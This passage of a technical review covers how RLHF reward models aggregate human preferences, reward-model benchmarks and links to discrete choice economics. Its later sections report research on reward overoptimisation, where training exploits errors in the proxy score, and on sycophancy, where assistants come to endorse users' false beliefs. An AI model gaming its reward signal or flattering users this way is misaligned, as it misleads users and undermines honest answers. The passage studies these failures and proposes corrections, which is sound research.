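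Nash learning also picks A in this example, because with only two answers, the policy with the best worst-case win rate gives the answer the majority prefers. Its guarantee is better because of how it performs on other populations.

Distortion is also a ratio, so it depends on where utility is zero. Adding 1 to everyone's utility for both answers leaves every choice the same but lowers the ratio from 1.6 to 1.2 (1.94/1.60). Gölz and colleagues need utilities with a fixed zero to define the ratio, but that zero can't be inferred from comparisons.

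### Guarantees for groups

A good average can hide poor results for particular groups. Brodkey and colleagues therefore designed GLHF, a method that gives people different policies depending on their groups. The developer names the groups in advance, and they may overlap. The method approaches the limit F(k) for every group at once using one comparison per person, measured against the best single policy for each group. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups require a larger total sample.

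The guarantee improves when group members agree. If they share a favourite answer, and the KL limit allows the policy to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and on ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen personas. They turned the ratings into comparisons for training and used held-out ratings to measure utility. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-off group when choices had no noise.

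| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

These losses are mild compared with the theoretical bound, which is infinite without noise. In the coffee study, the two methods that served everyone the same mixture did better than random picking on average but worse for the worst-off group. The researchers had seen the coffee data before and chose the groups partly by judgement, which may have made groups look more useful than they would be elsewhere. Both studies also involved a handful of fixed options, which is much simpler than training a language model.

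### Unanimity and majorities

Another way to judge the pooled fit is to check whether it meets basic requirements for voting rules, such as the two considered in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024). Pareto optimality requires one answer to score higher than another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the scores to follow a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists.

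Borda count meets the first requirement but not the second. In the earlier example, 60% rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. The majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, but B gets the highest score.

Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry can score one answer below another even when everyone prefers it. Their proof applies when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, as it is when only a reward model's final layer is trained. The following example uses the same idea as their proof. Answers P, Q, R and R′ have features (2, 1), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−0.001, 0.0015). Three quarters of the annotators give both features a weight of 1, and the rest give the first a weight of −2 and the second a weight of 1. Both groups prefer R′ to R. But the weights that best fit all the comparisons are about 0.58 and 0.25, which give R′ a slightly lower score than R.

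The fit has only two weights to account for six pairs of answers. The pair R and R′ has little influence on the weights because the two answers are nearly identical, so the other five pairs largely determine them. Real reward models usually train the features as well, which makes them more flexible, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work found the same failure in richer kinds of model. No estimate exists of how often the failure happens in practice. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear scores that violates both requirements less often than Bradley-Terry does.

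### The reply from one label per pair

RLHF works well even though the pooled fit breaks such basic rules. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to each pair usually having only one label, which makes its recorded share either 0% or 100%. The paper proves that when every pair has exactly one label, the scores order answers by their number of wins, and the fit satisfies pairwise majority consistency. The fit then also gives the top score to any answer that beats every other, called a Condorcet winner.

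But this result treats one person's label as the majority for each pair. In the 60/40 population with three answers, A is the true Condorcet winner. If a different random person labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. So even though the fit follows the labels, it may not reflect the population's majority preferences. A network that learns from many similar prompts also effectively averages their labels, which brings back the population shares and the Borda order.

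Xiao and colleagues call the consistency largely incidental, a result of limited budgets. For data with several labels per pair, they recommend replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The rule meets both requirements above when scores are unrestricted and annotators rank every answer, but it discards the size of each majority and therefore the information in choice noise.

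They also question whether an assistant should always give the answer most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer another, the assistant could give the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. A Bradley-Terry fit puts the difference between the two answers' rewards at log 1.5. Training with a KL penalty of β = 1 then produces exactly this 60/40 split, provided the starting model gives the two answers equal probability.

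### Cycles

Sometimes no ranking matches the majority preference on every pair. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's preferences are consistent. The Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split on every comparison.

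Xiao and colleagues cite a result showing that, even with three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes reward-based training as statistically fragile for this reason. But a cycle among hundreds of answers need not involve the best ones. If a large population ranked three answers at random, the majority preferences would form a cycle only about 9% of the time.

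A general preference model avoids the problem by taking both answers as input and predicting the share who prefer the first. One compact version gives each answer two numbers instead of one. If A has the pair (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log odds of preferring A are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Three points spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of about 0.9 exactly reproduce the example, in which each answer beats the next one two thirds of the time. But the model no longer ranks the answers, so choosing what the assistant should say requires a separate rule. Nash learning would have the assistant give each of the three answers a third of the time.

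### Reasons to misreport

Borda count can also reward people for misstating their preferences. In the example where 60% rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, B gets the top score. If the majority falsely claims to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with an unchanged 60%.

Lying about preferences to influence the scores takes coordination and some knowledge of the other people giving feedback, which hired annotators rarely have. It is a more realistic concern when an organised group can send feedback through a public product. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person.

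### Predicting a distribution of scores

One remedy is to keep the same comparisons but have the model predict a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two of these distributional models. One predicts a mean and a variance, and the other predicts probabilities for a set of evenly spaced scores. In both, a wide spread is meant to show that hidden context matters.

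The spread of the score distributions reflected the mixed criteria in HH-RLHF. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two together. The researchers then tried ranking answers by the 1st percentile of their score distributions, so that an answer had to do well under both criteria to rank highly.

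| Model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Evenly spaced scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from using the predicted distribution cautiously, which lowered helpfulness accuracy by about 2 percentage points compared with the ordinary model. Predicting a distribution without this caution didn't help.

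This approach relies on an added assumption, because comparisons alone can't separate an answer's mean score from its variance. The models also treat the scores of two answers as independent draws, although the same person judges both. A wide spread of scores doesn't show who disagrees or why.

### Keeping track of annotators

Recording who gave each label adds information. Suppose answers A and B each win half of their comparisons. Everyone might be indifferent, or half the population might firmly prefer each answer. If each annotator judges the pair twice, indifferent annotators will choose the same answer both times in half of cases, while those with a firm preference always will. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the population's whole distribution of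 preferences. A developer could then optimise average utility or a goal that gives more weight to the worst-off.

If the data identifies the annotators, the model can also be calibrated to each one. It can give annotator i a multiplier a_i, so that the log odds of picking A are a_i × (r(A) − r(B)). A careless annotator gets a small multiplier, so their choices no longer shrink the gaps between the shared scores. With numerical ratings, the model can also correct for people who rate everything high or low. Comparisons don't need this correction because an offset that applies to both responses cancels.

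Calibration can't resolve real disagreement, because multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. In the original 60/40 example, B has the higher average utility because the majority barely cares. If a developer stretches everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 over the two answers, the majority's values become 1 for A and 0 for B, and the minority's become 0 and 1. A then has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4. This correction is right if the majority used the scale cautiously, but if they were close to indifferent, it erases the evidence of how little they cared. The developer can't tell which is true from the annotators' ratings or choices without some common standard for comparing people.

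### Using several scores

A developer can also train separate reward models for separate criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. This requires labels that record which criterion the annotator used. The developer then has to decide how to weigh the criteria against each other, whereas in the combined HH-RLHF model the mix of training data determined the weighting. Separate scores don't help when people disagree about a single criterion, such as what counts as harmful.

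Another approach is to train a collection of reward models that together represent the range of views. Brodkey and colleagues describe work by Halpern and others (2025) in which the share of models that prefer one answer to another must match the share of annotators who do. This doesn't require annotator identities or predefined groups. In the 60/40 example, 60% of the models would prefer A and 40% would prefer B. The collection preserves the disagreement that a single score hides, but if choices have no noise, it still provides no evidence that the minority cares ten times as much.

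## What the trained network responds to, and what optimisation does to the score

Annotators see only a tiny fraction of the answers that a reward model scores. The network scores the rest by generalising from features that were more common in the preferred answers in its training data. Those features can differ from the ones that made the answers good, and training an assistant on the score tends to produce answers whose scores most overstate their quality.

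### Features that accompany quality

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scores two answers about the function of mitochondria in a cell. The model gave 1.23 to a brief, correct answer that they generate energy, and −0.92 to a longer, more technical answer that wrongly says they make proteins. The model ranked the answers correctly, but the scores don't show whether it responded to the first answer's accuracy, its brevity or both.

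The training data may not settle the question either. Suppose a score is the sum of points for being correct and points for being longer, and the correct answer in every training pair is also the longer one. The table shows the correct answer's lead under three ways of dividing the points.

| Points for being correct | Points for being longer | Lead when the correct answer is longer | Lead when the correct answer is shorter |
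|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

All three fit the training data equally well, but the third prefers the wrong answer whenever the correct one is shorter. Real datasets contain some pairs in which the correct answer isn't the longer one, but a network can measure length easily and may be unable to recognise a mistake about tax law, so length can remain its best available predictor of which answer people prefer. Headings, lists and a confident tone can also become predictors, because they often appear in answers that are good for other reasons.

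Annotators may directly reward answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites Sharma and others (2024), who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. An annotator might find such an answer more supportive, or might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, but they don't test this.

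More varied comparisons can correct a reward model that uses length as a stand-in for accuracy, but not one that has accurately learned that annotators like agreement.

### How well reward models choose

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users. For most prompts, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and it passes if the right answer gets the highest score. Guessing would pass 25% of the time. The table shows results for two models in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one with the highest average in 2025.

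| What the test covers | Best model (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Related model (Qwen3, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 79.9 |
| Precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 50.0 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 77.0 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 96.4 |
| Questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 72.9 |
| Average | 84.1 | 78.4 |

These figures mostly measure how well a model recognises correct answers, not how well it predicts people's choices. Malik and colleagues used programs, majority votes among AI answers, AI judges and manual checks to decide which answers were right, partly because human preferences are subjective.

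*DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Qwen3 model from the table against human choices. The pairs came from Arena, the company behind the Chatbot Arena website, and included only those where the person had picked a winner. The paper also tested Arena's own reward model, which has 32 billion parameters and was trained on more than five million human comparisons.

| Type of prompt | Pairs | Public model | Arena's model |
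|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% |
| Maths | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% |

The public model's coding result was barely better than the 50% that guessing would give, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Arena's model did much better on the same pairs, so people's inconsistency, which limits how well any model can do on such pairs, can't explain the public model's result. Arena's model is larger and learned from far more human comparisons. If these came mostly from Arena's own users, it also had the advantage of learning from the kind of people whose choices it had to predict.

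The same public model can therefore do well on RewardBench 2 and still predict poorly which answers Arena's users prefer. On maths, it picks the one right answer out of four 77% of the time, so it must score the right answer above any given wrong one at least that often. People comparing two solutions don't always choose the correct one, and when both are correct they have to choose on other grounds.

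Li and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 18 chat models by their answers to 500 everyday prompts. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A correlation this low suggests that the two reward models consistently favour different kinds of answers. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to noise in the scores, but random mistakes should mostly cancel over 500 prompts. A developer who compares assistants by average score could reach a different conclusion by switching reward models.

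### What accuracy leaves out

A benchmark that checks only which answer scores highest can't test how far apart the scores are. Suppose two reward models score four answers to "Name a colour of the rainbow", and the starting assistant is equally likely to give each answer. The table shows what training with a KL penalty of β = 1 would do.

| Answer | Score from model 1 | Share after training | Score from model 2 | Share after training |
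|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 5.0 | 40.9% | 9.0 | 99.7% |
| Green | 4.8 | 33.5% | 3.0 | 0.2% |
| Blue | 4.5 | 24.8% | 1.1 | 0.04% |
| Brown | 1.0 | 0.7% | 1.0 | 0.03% |

Both models score every right answer above the wrong one, so they are equally accurate at comparing pairs of answers. But training the assistant with the second would make it say "red" almost every time.

Malik and colleagues wrote 102 questions with several right answers each for one part of RewardBench 2. The test checks whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. It is one of the few benchmark tests of the spacing between scores, but it covers only spacing within a prompt, so it doesn't show whether a gap of 2 means the same thing for two different questions.

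*DualEval* compares scores across prompts. It puts all the scores in a domain on a common scale and treats two very low scores on the same prompt as evidence that both answers failed. But each prompt's scores have their own arbitrary zero, so two low scores may reflect the prompt instead of the answers. Li and colleagues report that their method identifies these double failures well, but they define the failures by the same low scores, without asking people whether the answers were bad.

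### What the scores track

Huo and colleagues looked inside a range of reward models. They kept the networks fixed and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from the internal state that the final layer turns into a score. They did this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has an easier version in which each quality has two labels, such as "succinct" and "verbose".

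Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively, although none ranked high on all six qualities. Their results support this conclusion for harmlessness but hardly for the other five. Two reward models from different developers, one with 13 billion parameters and one with 2 billion, got nearly identical sets of six accuracies: 54.5%, 71.7%, about 72.5%, 74.5%, 82.2% and 90.9%. The values appear in a different order for each model, which suggests that one row of the published results has its columns shifted. Both sets of probes probably gave the most common label every time. Excluding the row that seems shifted, no model in the main results beat these figures by more than 0.2 points on any quality except harmlessness, where the best model reached 90.9%, far above 54.5%.

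A successful probe would show only that the internal state contains information about a quality. The final layer might give that information zero weight, so a reward model could encode an answer's length perfectly without length affecting the score.

To see which qualities the scores depend on, Huo and colleagues measured how close the network's internal state for an answer was to typical examples of each quality. The request "How to make a pipe bomb?" was close to the harmlessness examples, as expected. Some answers were far from the examples of all six qualities, and the researchers say the basis for those scores remains uncertain. Like the probes, this measure is limited because it ignores the weights in the final layer.

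*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with annotators by looking at which answers they preferred. The researchers took 21 principles for AI behaviour and had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better followed each one. They called it a consensus when at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. The table shows how often different judges went against a consensus on Anthropic's harmlessness data and on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset.

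| Judge | Anthropic data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model from Llama 3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model from Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for the dataset | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.65% | 0.93% |

On the Anthropic data, the reward models went against the consensus less often than the annotators whose labels they were trained on. Random slips by the annotators could explain this, since training on many labels averages them out. The remaining disagreement probably has several causes, which may include mistakes by the reward models and annotators consistently caring about something outside the 21 principles. Buyl and colleagues call going against a consensus arbitrary, but the consensus is GPT-4o's reading of principles that the annotators never saw. GPT-4o itself almost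 never went against the consensus, which shows how much the measure favours judges that resemble it.

When principles conflicted, the researchers recorded which one the judge's choice followed, then used a formula like Bradley-Terry to calculate a priority for each principle. They report that reward models fine-tuned on human preferences could closely match the annotators' priorities, but that RLHF didn't reliably make the assistant match them. On the Anthropic data, the Llama 3 assistant went against the consensus 66.1% of the time before RLHF and 67.3% afterwards, compared with 21.8% for its reward model. The researchers tested the assistant by asking it to choose between two answers, so RLHF may have changed its own writing more than its judgements.

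Reward models can disagree widely about answers unlike those in their training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models score answers of a single token, which is a word or part of one. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the models ranked the tokens very differently, even when the models came from the same developer. Three of the ten were Skywork models that placed third, fifth and tenth on the original RewardBench in January 2025. Models that are highly accurate on ordinary pairs can therefore still disagree widely on unusual answers.

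These disagreements may come partly from the starting language models. A reward model begins with the associations its language model has learned, and preference training corrects them only where the labels provide relevant evidence. Two of those Skywork models started from Gemma 2 and the third from Llama 3.1. Malik and colleagues found that the choice of starting model affected what a reward model could do, even within one model family.

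### When training pursues the score

These errors would matter less if the assistant kept giving the same kinds of answers that annotators had compared, but training changes its answers to raise the score. Suppose annotators compare answers of 100 to 300 words, and longer answers are better within that range. The table uses an invented measure of quality that peaks at 400 words, and a reward model that extends the trend from the labelled answers in a straight line.

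| Length in words | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 600 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 800 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

The reward model orders every labelled pair correctly and gets the gaps nearly right. A little training on its scores improves the assistant's answers by moving their length towards 400 words. Further training keeps raising the score but makes the answers worse. A score can match people's preferences closely on ordinary answers but not on the answers that training selects.

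Researchers call this overoptimisation. The classic experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the effect with people would have taken an enormous number of labels, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers for a proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger proxies and more training data allowed higher gold scores.

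Simple formulas described the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and b be positive constants fitted to each experiment. The change in the gold score was approximately

d(a − b·d) for picking the best of n answers

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning

The constants differ between the two methods. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The constant b measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading, so a developer would need b to know when to stop optimising. But estimating b requires the gold score, and a developer can't tell from the proxy score that the peak has passed.

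The gold scorer was itself a neural network similar to the proxies, so the experiment shows what happens when one reward model imitates another. The constants for human judgement could be quite different. The experiment also leaves out errors in human labels, since the gold model's labels were correct by definition.

Quality declines in this way only if the errors in the score are especially large among the highest-scoring answers, as they are for the 800-word answer in the table. Random errors wouldn't necessarily cause a decline. If every answer's score were its true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality were also normally distributed, choosing higher-scoring answers would still improve quality on average, though by less than the score rose.

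### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira and colleagues) uses "sycophancy" to mean endorsing a user's false belief. It explains how optimisation can turn a modest tendency towards sycophancy in the scores into a much larger one in the assistant. OpenAI has partly blamed short-term preference signals for a rise in sycophancy in GPT-4o in 2025.

The explanation follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose the user's message contains a false belief, and a share p of the starting model's answers agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ the average over answers that correct the user. After training, the share that agrees is

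p·m₁ / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

This is larger than p exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If 30% of answers agree at first and m₁ is twice m₀, the share rises to 46%. If 1% agree at first, it rises to only 2%. Training therefore has little to amplify when the starting model confidently gives the right answer whatever the user believes.

When training is weak (β is large), exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. Comparing m₁ with m₀ then reduces to comparing the average scores of the two groups. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the gap between these averages equals the average log odds that annotators prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. The researchers use this quantity to measure annotators' bias towards agreement.

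The average log odds can be negative even when annotators usually prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a counterexample in which most agreeing answers are fairly popular and a few are extremely unpopular. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0, 90% of agreeing answers score 1, and the other 10% score −10. Annotators would prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 66% of the time, but the average score of agreeing answers would be −0.1, so very weak training would slightly reduce agreement.

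Stronger training can reverse this effect, because exp(r/β) gives very low scores almost no weight. The same weighting lets a few very high scores dominate. In a second invented case, every correcting answer scores 1, 90% of agreeing answers score 0, and the other 10% score 3. The table shows the results for both cases if half the starting model's answers agree.

| | A few terrible agreeing answers | A few excellent agreeing answers |
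|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the agreeing answer | 66% | 33% |
| Average score, agreeing minus correcting | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Share agreeing after training, β = 10 | 50.8% | 48.4% |
| β = 2 | 59.8% | 45.0% |
| β = 1 | 71.0% | 51.7% |
| β = 0.5 | 86.9% | 84.8% |

In the second case, annotators prefer the correction two thirds of the time. Moderate training makes the assistant correct people more often, but strong training makes it agree with them 85% of the time, because strong training concentrates on the few agreeing answers with the highest scores. Neither the average score nor the usual winner of a comparison predicts this reversal.

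Picking the best of n answers has a similar effect. As n grows, it also favours whichever kind of answer is more common among the very highest scores.

### Testing the mechanism

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to answers that agree with the user. Some prompts were factual questions with an added hint of the user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenged the assistant's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave a correction, and scored them with three public reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

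This is a substantial minority, but on most prompts the scores favoured the correction. The researchers chose reward models trained on human comparisons and small enough to score many answers with little compute, so larger models that developers use could behave differently. The figure may also partly reflect style, because the agreeing answers came from a model instructed to support the user, and the researchers didn't control for differences in length or warmth. One of the prompts they print asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which leaves nothing to correct.

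A second test checked whether the difference in average scores predicts the effect of selecting high-scoring answers. The researchers had another language model write ordinary answers, without telling it to agree or disagree, and kept the highest-scoring of N answers. On prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher in the first test, the selected answers agreed more often as N increased. On the other prompts, they agreed less often. The difference measured on deliberately opposed answers therefore carried over to answers written without such instructions. The direction of the effect isn't surprising, because the same reward model did the scoring in both tests. A version of the answer-writing model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic overall than the version before such training, but this is a single comparison.

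The theory also suggests a correction. Before training, a developer can subtract

β·log(m₁/m₀)

from the score of every agreeing answer whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. The trained assistant then agrees exactly as often as the starting model did. In the earlier example, where m₁ was twice m₀ and β might be 1, the penalty would be 0.69. Shapira and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change, measured by KL divergence from the usual trained policy, that prevents an increase.

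Applying the penalty requires detecting agreement and knowing that the user's belief is false. The detector can also make mistakes, and training against it may produce answers that endorse a false belief too subtly for it to detect. The researchers didn't test the full procedure.

### Staying where the score is reliable

If scores are least reliable on unfamiliar answers, leaving those answers out of training may help. Huo and colleagues tested this with their measure of closeness, discarding any answer during reinforcement learning whose internal state was too far from all their typical examples. The resulting assistant was preferred to its starting version in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. This suggests that distance helps identify scores that shouldn't be trusted, though each method's win rate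 comes from a single training run.

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted well how good it was at picking the best of several answers, but predicted its value in reinforcement learning less reliably. Results could be much worse if the reward model and the assistant started from different families of language models, so the top reward model on the leaderboard won't necessarily produce the best assistant.

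Developers can also collect new comparisons between answers from the partly trained assistant. In the length example, people would soon see that 800-word answers are worse than 400-word ones, and the next reward model could learn this. New comparisons would help much less with sycophancy if the annotators preferred agreement, since the new labels would contain the same preference.

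## How the score compares with Bradley-Terry scales used in preference elicitation

Economists, psychologists and market researchers also fit the Bradley-Terry formula to people's choices, but to measure preferences rather than to train an assistant. Some of their scales support conclusions that a reward model's score can't, such as how many dollars an improvement is worth. Because the formula is the same, the difference must come from how researchers collect the choices and which options they offer.

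### The same formula with different data

Koyejo, in *Human Preference Models*, presents Bradley-Terry as one of a family of discrete choice models, which predict what people pick from a limited set of options. In the simplest version, the utility of an option is βz plus random noise. Here z lists the option's attributes, such as price and travel time, and β lists their weights. With Gumbel noise, the probability of picking option 1 over option 2 is

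P(1 over 2) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(z₁ − z₂)))

The economist Daniel McFadden used choice models that score each option by a weighted sum of its attributes, βz, to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's BART trains before the system opened. A reward model replaces βz with the output of a neural network.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who treat a model as a set of restrictions that data could prove false, with reinforcement learning researchers, who treat it as a simulator to run. A developer can be content with a reward model that produces a good assistant even if its assumptions about annotators are wrong, but an economist estimating the value of a shorter commute has to defend the model's assumptions about how people choose.

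The table compares typical practice in choice experiments and reward modelling. Chatbot leaderboards fall between the two.

| | Choice experiment | Chatbot leaderboard | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Options described by a few attributes | A few hundred chatbots at most | Any text, mostly never compared |
| Comparisons | Many per attribute | Thousands per chatbot | Often one per answer |
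| Choice of pairs | Planned by the researcher | Set by the site, on prompts users bring | Whatever answers the developer generated |
| Who chooses | A sample of the people of interest | Volunteers judging their own prompts | Mostly hired annotators |
| What the fit gives | Weights for a group or for each person | One score per chatbot | One score per answer, pooled over people |

Planning the pairs matters a great deal. In the earlier example, the correct answer was always longer, so the data couldn't show whether its 2-point advantage came from correctness or length. A choice experiment would include a short correct answer against a long wrong one. People would pick the correct answer 88% of the time if the advantage came entirely from correctness, 50% if it came equally from both, and 12% if it came entirely from length. A hundred choices on that pair would be enough to distinguish these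 cases.

Economists also have data from outside experiments, such as purchase records. They call this revealed preference data, and they call choices made in experiments stated preference data. Koyejo notes that real choices may be more accurate, because people don't always respond well to hypothetical ones, but that real choices may not cover all the options of interest. Annotation has some of the drawbacks of each. Annotators read actual answers, but they seldom face the consequences of their choice, and the pairs they see often leave out the most informative comparison.

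### Testing whether one number is enough

Researchers can check whether a single number per item describes people's choices when people compare the same items from a fixed list repeatedly. One check is stochastic transitivity. The weak version requires that if most choices favour A over B and most favour B over C, most favour A over C. The strong version also requires the majority for A over C to be at least as large as the larger of the other two majorities.

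Any model that gives each item one utility and uses the same increasing curve for every pair satisfies the strong version. A violation of it therefore rules out all such models, whether the curve is logistic, normal or some other increasing function.

The earlier spelling example fails this test. The third answer tied with the clean copy, so strong transitivity requires it to beat the copy with the typo at least as often as the clean copy did, which was 99.3% of the time. It won only 51% of the time. Weak transitivity still holds because the third answer won more than half the time. Thirty repeats of each pair would reveal a failure this large, but preference datasets rarely contain repeats.

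Researchers can also test the independence of irrelevant alternatives, Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available, by removing an option and seeing whether the fitted weights change. Suppose half of a city's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company paints half of its buses blue. Under the axiom, the odds between car and red bus stay at one to one, so the formula predicts that a third of commuters will choose each option, when in fact about half would still drive.

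Ordinary preference data can't fail this test because annotators see only two answers at a time. The test matters when they see more, as in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, where annotators picked the best of four texts. Three near-copies of one text could have split its support, just as the buses did.

Both failures arise because similar options share much of their noise. Koyejo describes correcting this by letting the noise terms be correlated and estimating the correlations along with the utilities. The gap between the two copies in the spelling example would then be small, with little independent noise around it. Estimating correlations takes many comparisons among the same items, which choice experiments can provide.

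### How a price supplies the unit

Suppose a choice experiment varies a product's quality and price, and the fitted weights are 0.8 for an improvement in quality and −0.2 for each extra dollar. Paying $4 more lowers utility by 0.8, which offsets the improvement, so the improvement is worth $4. In general, willingness to pay is a ratio of coefficients (lecture slides, *Discrete Choice Modeling*).

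Each fitted weight is the true weight divided by the unknown noise scale, so doubling the noise halves both weights and leaves their ratio unchanged.

| | Original noise | Doubled noise |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on quality | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weight on each dollar | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Share picking the better version at the same price | 69% | 60% |
| Share picking the better version at $4 more | 50% | 50% |
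| Value of the improvement | $4 | $4 |

Noisier choices move the first share towards 50%, but they don't change the price at which people split evenly.

A reward model has no price term. If annotators become twice as noisy, a score gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.4, and nothing else in the data shows that noise was the cause. Dividing the gap by the weight of some other feature would cancel the noise, but the result would be an odd quantity, such as the number of extra words that a correct fact is worth. Extra words improve some answers and worsen others, so they make a poor unit of value. A developer could measure value in money by charging different amounts for the two answers in each comparison, or by asking directly what an improvement is worth, as Whitfill and Slocum did.

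Choice experiments often fix the zero of the scale as well, by letting people choose neither product. If the utility of "neither" is set to 0, a positive score means that people would rather have the product than go without it. An annotator who has to pick one of two bad answers can't show that they would rather have neither.

Price ratios are difficult to interpret when someone barely reacts to price in the experiment, because their price weight is close to zero and dividing by it gives a very large value. With a weight of −0.01 instead of −0.2, the same improvement appears to be worth $80. That person may be rich, or may have ignored the price column.

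### Telling noise from taste

Noise also gets in the way when researchers compare groups. Suppose three groups answer the same survey.

| Group | Weight on quality | Weight on each dollar | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 | $4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | $4 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −0.1 | $8 |

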